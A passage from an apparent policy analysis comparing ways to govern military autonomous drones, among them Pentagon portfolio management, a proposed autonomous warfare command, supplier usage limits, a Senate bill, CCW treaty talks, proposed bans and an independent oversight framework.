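- decide what information is secret
- lead dealings with Congress on these programmes.

The power to halt fielding could be very valuable. If ten brigades reported trouble with raised loaders, one person could stop deliveries to all of them. But the same memo tells the rest of the Pentagon that "speed of execution is paramount", and the manager must report progress every month. Under that pressure, the manager would set the tests, judge the results and decide who may see them.

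Some checks remain outside the manager's control. The under secretary for policy still leads on policy, and the Pentagon's general counsel supervises the manager's lawyers. By law, the director of operational testing reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary, although the memo doesn't mention that office. The manager has no authority over how commanders use their forces, so commanders still choose between approval, a veto and an area authorisation.

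An executive board advises the manager. The deputy secretary, who can waive the senior review, chairs the board, and three of the four officials who carry out that review sit on it. Those officials may find it harder to refuse a weapon after months of helping to speed its progress.

The memo doesn't name anyone to accept residual risk. The army's top acquisition official presumably still accepts high risks, but the army must now run its drone programmes under the manager's direction. The official could therefore accept a risk while someone else controls the money that would reduce it.

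### A command that buys and fights

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, with "service-like authorities". Congress must authorise a new combatant command. According to Vincent, the planners intend to discuss its powers, including those over acquisition, with Congress by 31 December and to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. They describe its mission as building and sustaining cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and "winning the cost exchange" (roughly, making the enemy spend more than you do). They don't mention human judgment or civilian harm in that description.

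The Senate Armed Services Committee has recommended a command for robotics and autonomous systems. Liang writes that its responsibilities would include training, doctrine and operational use. The command could improve oversight because crews would train to one standard and specialists could compare failures across units.

The command might both buy the drones and fly them. Acquisition officials need the user's agreement before they accept a high or serious risk, but that agreement is a much weaker check if buyer and user answer to the same general. Congress could let the command buy equipment but require agreement from the regional command where the drones will fly. People living there would still have no say, but the agreement would come from someone whose priorities differ from the buyer's.

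### Limits set by a supplier

A company that sells AI can also refuse to support some uses, as Anthropic did with fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its Claude models had reportedly been running inside Maven during the war with Iran, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

Anthropic's reason for the limit on weapons was mainly practical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February 2026 that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that the best current models weren't reliable enough to run them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. In effect, the company wanted better evidence before weapons became more autonomous, rather than a permanent ban.

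The Pentagon insisted that suppliers allow any lawful use. Its spokesman said the department had no interest in using the models for either of the disputed purposes, but would not let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions. A commander also has good reason to avoid software whose maker might object during a campaign. The department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued in March.

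NSPM-11 addresses the dispute directly, though it doesn't name Anthropic. Besides restricting changes to the software, it requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year, which they must report to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The memorandum doesn't require them to tell Congress. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) expects the four aims to become contract requirements.

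The rule most clearly prohibits a remote switch, and that seems right. A company that could turn off targeting software during a battle could get soldiers killed, and so could a hacker who broke into the company. It is less clear whether the rule also covers a model trained to refuse certain requests, or a contract that forbids certain uses but gives the company no means of stopping them.

Limits that suppliers set on the use of their products are a weak form of oversight. A company isn't accountable to voters, may never learn how the armed forces secretly use its product, and can drop its limits when it wants the contract. Other firms may also take its place. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet.

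A supplier often knows best how its software fails. The government can reasonably insist on deciding how the software is used and still be obliged to hear the supplier's warnings. If a company states that its model isn't reliable enough to select targets, the official who approves that use should have to explain in writing why the company is wrong or why the risk is worth taking. The official could file the explanation with the risk acceptance.

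### What the Senate committee would put into law

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill that would turn parts of Directive 3000.09 into law. A defense secretary can rewrite the directive, but would need Congress to change those parts once they were law. By Liang's account, most of the language on autonomy came from a bill that the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons had introduced two days earlier, and the Republican majority accepted it. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

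| Requirement in the committee's text | What it might mean for the drone unit |
|---|---|
| Human operators can supervise the weapon | The operator sees what each drone is doing |
| Someone can intervene or end its operation | The drone has working veto and abort commands |
| Fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control | A pilot can take over if the software fails |
| Controllers receive adequate monitoring data | The screen shows video, the state of the link and the attacks remaining |
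| The system keeps records of target selection | The army stores the images, label and software version behind each attack |
| The operational test office ensures that the weapon works against adaptive enemies | Testers try decoys and jamming |
| The senior review becomes law | The secretary can't abolish it by rewriting the directive |

The bill would also write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Its list makes that vague phrase more concrete by naming features that testers can look for.

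A drone with a radio and an abort button arguably allows for supervision and termination even while jamming prevents anyone from reaching it. If lawmakers mean that a person must be able to stop every attack, authorising a drone to attack within an area would be illegal whenever the link is down, which is when commanders most want to do it. Congress should say whether the link must work during every attack or the drone only has to carry the equipment, because otherwise Pentagon lawyers will decide.

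The record-keeping requirement covers the data and the "logic" behind a target. The army can store the software's inputs and outputs, but a program trained on labelled images may have no readable chain of reasoning to record. An explanation generated afterwards could look convincing and still be wrong about what caused the output.

The text also prohibits using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. That would be a useful safeguard now that the earlier executive guidance has been cancelled. The prohibition doesn't cover using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban in a separate bill. A president could therefore make the final decision from a list of targets produced by software, and would face the same difficulty as an officer who sees only a red symbol on a map.

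None of this had become law by 8 December 2026, and neither had the incident repository in the same bill. If the review becomes law, it will limit what the yearly updates under NSPM-11 can remove. Liang's account mentions no change to who accepts residual risk and no maximum error rate.

### A legal minimum for human involvement

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to go further and set a minimum level of human involvement in lethal attacks, including the five-second delay. It argues that commanders want autonomy when there is too much data, too little time or no radio link, which is also when learned software is more likely to encounter unfamiliar situations and a person is less able to catch its mistakes.

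The group also argues that Congress has limited time to act. Once the Pentagon has bought a weapon, companies and units come to depend on it, and lawmakers have to impose new rules on equipment already in service. For example, the Army corps that came to rely on Maven and a small staff would have trouble adapting if a new rule required many more people.

The proposal would also require suppliers to show, before the government awards a contract, that their AI systems meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. Suppliers would also provide a "model card", a standard document listing the tests performed, representative training data, known failure modes and appropriate uses. A card that mentioned tractors with raised loaders could have warned the army before it bought the drone unit's software.

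A card written before the contract will soon be out of date if developers keep retraining the software, so each new version would need its own card. The standard for explainability is harder to set. A strict standard may exclude most learned recognition programs, including accurate ones, but a supplier can meet a loose one by drawing a coloured box around the part of the picture that influenced the label.

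The group proposes letting a commander waive the delay. Without this exception, the law could stop a unit from defending itself. But the waiver has a similar problem, because the commander who wants more autonomy would also decide whether the exception applies.

### Banning some weapons and restricting the rest

An American law wouldn't restrict another country's drones. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties make decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

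Most supporters of a new treaty favour two tiers. States would ban some autonomous weapons outright and restrict how armed forces use the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, proposed an influential version in 2021. It would ban weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and also weapons designed or used to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit:

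- targets, to objects that are military by nature
- area, duration and number of attacks
- situations of use, for example to places without civilians
- human involvement, so that people can supervise the weapon and intervene in time.

These restrictions resemble the limits that define an oversight step. The difference is that better test results could never lift the ban.

Approving each attack would probably satisfy this version, because a person decides on each target. The veto arrangement might satisfy it on an empty steppe but probably not during a harvest, and a 30-second warning may not give a person enough time to intervene. Authorising an area would not satisfy it whenever jamming stopped anyone from recalling the drones. It is also debatable whether an attack on a tank counts as an attack on an object or on the people inside it.

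The GGE on LAWS, an expert group under the CCW, has been drafting possible elements of an agreement. Its *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The word "combination" could cover the targeting software at headquarters as well as the drone. Directive 3000.09 is less clear about whether such software is included. The states involved agreed that no part of the text is final until the whole text is.

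### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Support for moving from discussion to negotiation grew before the CCW's review conference in November 2026. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries in calling the expert group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the number of supporting countries had passed 70 a year later. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a larger count, but according to Jurist it includes states that are only open to negotiating such an instrument.

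The committee chair, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, ending with a draft protocol. Seven countries had wanted 25 days and a draft in 2027 alone, as Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, then described how the proposal changed during the conference:

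1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
3. On Friday afternoon, delegates considered a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law.
4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text called for states to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
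5. By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Løvold and Jurist both report that the expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only after the drafting whether it should be binding. That decision will also need consensus, so Russia and the United States could each block a binding protocol then. Løvold supports a treaty, and some of Løvold's account rests on what delegates reportedly said about closed meetings.

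Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons, and raised procedural objections. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not written for automated targeting decisions.

Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". That is generous but has some basis, since the group's 2023 mandate was to formulate "elements of an instrument" and it may now draft the instrument itself. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for a treaty, called the result an "empty agreement" in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration*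 (2026) and urged states to take the issue to another forum.

After the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines, Canada led talks outside it that produced the 1997 mine ban treaty. A group of willing states could similarly agree on firm limits for autonomous weapons without Russian or American consent. The limits wouldn't bind Russia or the United States, but they might make other countries more reluctant to buy or host such weapons. States can also leave a treaty when a threat grows. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all moved to leave the mine ban in 2025 because of the danger from Russia.

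Compliance would be harder to check than it is for landmines. An inspector can recognise a landmine, but a drone that needs approval for every attack can look identical to one that doesn't, and its owner may be able to switch it from one to the other with a software setting. States could require tamper-resistant records of each attack and let trusted inspectors examine them, though few armies would agree to that in wartime.

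### Why some would forbid the upper steps

Many campaigners believe no amount of testing would justify the drone unit's upper steps. Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and require meaningful human control over the rest. Some automatic functions, such as a ship's defence against missiles, could remain legal under suitable limits.

One reason is the moral argument, made by campaigners, that a machine which picks a person from sensor data reduces that person to a pattern and so violates human dignity, even if the target is lawful. A lower error rate doesn't answer this objection. A critic can reply that artillery crews don't consider each soldier as an individual either, and that a victim has more interest in surviving than in who made the decision. But an artillery officer at least chooses what to fire at, whereas when a commander authorises an area, the drone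 may destroy a vehicle that nobody has looked at.

Area authorisations also raise a legal problem. Whether a crew is surrendering or an attack is proportionate can depend on what is happening at the moment of the attack, but a commander who authorised the area 30 minutes earlier made his judgment before then. Supporters can answer that strict limits make such changes unlikely, though this is more convincing in a desert than on farmland.

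Campaigners also distrust the oversight gates themselves, because drones that now need approval to attack already have the software to attack without it, and an army in difficulty will be tempted to use that software. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned before the conference that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". The Future of Life Institute says these weapons are already killing civilians and spreading to dangerous groups. A treaty could make finished weapons harder to buy, but it would do less to stop a group from putting free recognition software on a commercial drone.

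A ban would be much easier to explain than a system of tests and exceptions, and officials couldn't gradually weaken it through individual approvals. Its drawback is that it would still apply if a future weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers do. People who think a machine should never choose whom to kill will accept that, but for those who mainly want fewer civilian deaths, the case for a ban depends on whether armies would refuse weapons that fail the tests. The case is stronger for weapons that target people than for those that target tanks, because software can't be used to tell from a person's outline whether he is a fighter or a farmer with a rifle.

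### Checks before, during and after use

Even under better rules, nobody may be overseeing the weapon while it is in use. The Dutch researcher Ilse Verdiesen developed a framework for finding such gaps, which divides oversight into three periods and three layers. The technical layer is the weapon, the socio-technical layer is the people who operate it, and the governance layer is the institutions that supervise them. The drone unit's checks could be sorted by period and layer in the same way.

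| | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Testers measure errors; engineers set limits | The drone enforces its limits and sends video | Cameras record the damage |
| Socio-technical | Crews train; the commander chooses the area | The operator watches and can veto | The unit reviews recordings and writes a report |
| Governance | Officials and lawyers review the weapon | No independent check | Officials review the mission |

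Verdiesen found the same gap for autonomous weapons in general, in that no independent mechanism monitors them during use. Existing military controls can limit where and for how long a weapon operates, and which weapons a force may use, but they are less able to ensure that an operator can effectively supervise a fast and complex machine.

An outside body could track the running total of wrong attacks and suspend an arrangement within a day, though it could not intervene within a 30-second warning. For the drone unit, the body might be a small team with security clearances and live access to recordings, reporting to an inspector general outside the brigade. If the team noticed three attacks on tractors in one afternoon, it could order the unit before the next morning to go back to approving each attack.

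Commanders would reasonably object that an outsider could remove a capability in the middle of a battle. The team's power could therefore be limited to suspending the veto and area arrangements, and a general could overrule the team in writing. Even this would need many more trained reviewers than the Pentagon's oversight offices seem to have. The framework also doesn't set a limit on wrong attacks, so somebody would have to set one before the drones flew.

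### The models compared

Several of these models could operate together. For example, a treaty could ban some weapons while Congress sets minimum requirements for the rest and an independent team monitors their use. The answers below for proposals that nobody has adopted are partly inferences.

| Model | Who defines the steps | Who may raise autonomy | Who accepts the risk | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
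| Executive discretion under NSPM-11 | The defense secretary, under the president's orders | Senior officials approve the weapon; commanders choose within the approval | Acquisition officials, with the user's agreement for larger risks | Congress, from the reports it receives |
| Portfolio manager and new command | The manager sets safety standards; the command may write doctrine | The manager can advance or halt a programme; commanders choose how to use the weapon | Apparently the same acquisition officials | The deputy secretary and the operational test office |
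| Supplier limits | The company, for its own product | The company, by relaxing its terms | The government, for the uses the company allows | The company, if it can see how the customer uses the product |
| Senate committee's text | Congress lists required features; the Pentagon supplies the details | Senior officials, after a review required by law | Apparently the same acquisition officials | The operational test office and Congress |
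| Legal minimum for human involvement | Congress sets the minimum | Commanders, by waiver | In effect, the commander who grants the waiver | Congress, after a waiver |
| Two-tier treaty | States, jointly | Each state, within the treaty's limits | Each state, for weapons that remain legal | Other states, with difficulty |
| Ban on the upper steps | States, jointly | Nobody, beyond the ban | Nobody, for the banned uses | Other states and campaigners, with difficulty |
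| Oversight before, during and after use | The existing authorities | The existing authorities, unless an independent body suspends the arrangement | The existing authorities | An independent body, including during use |
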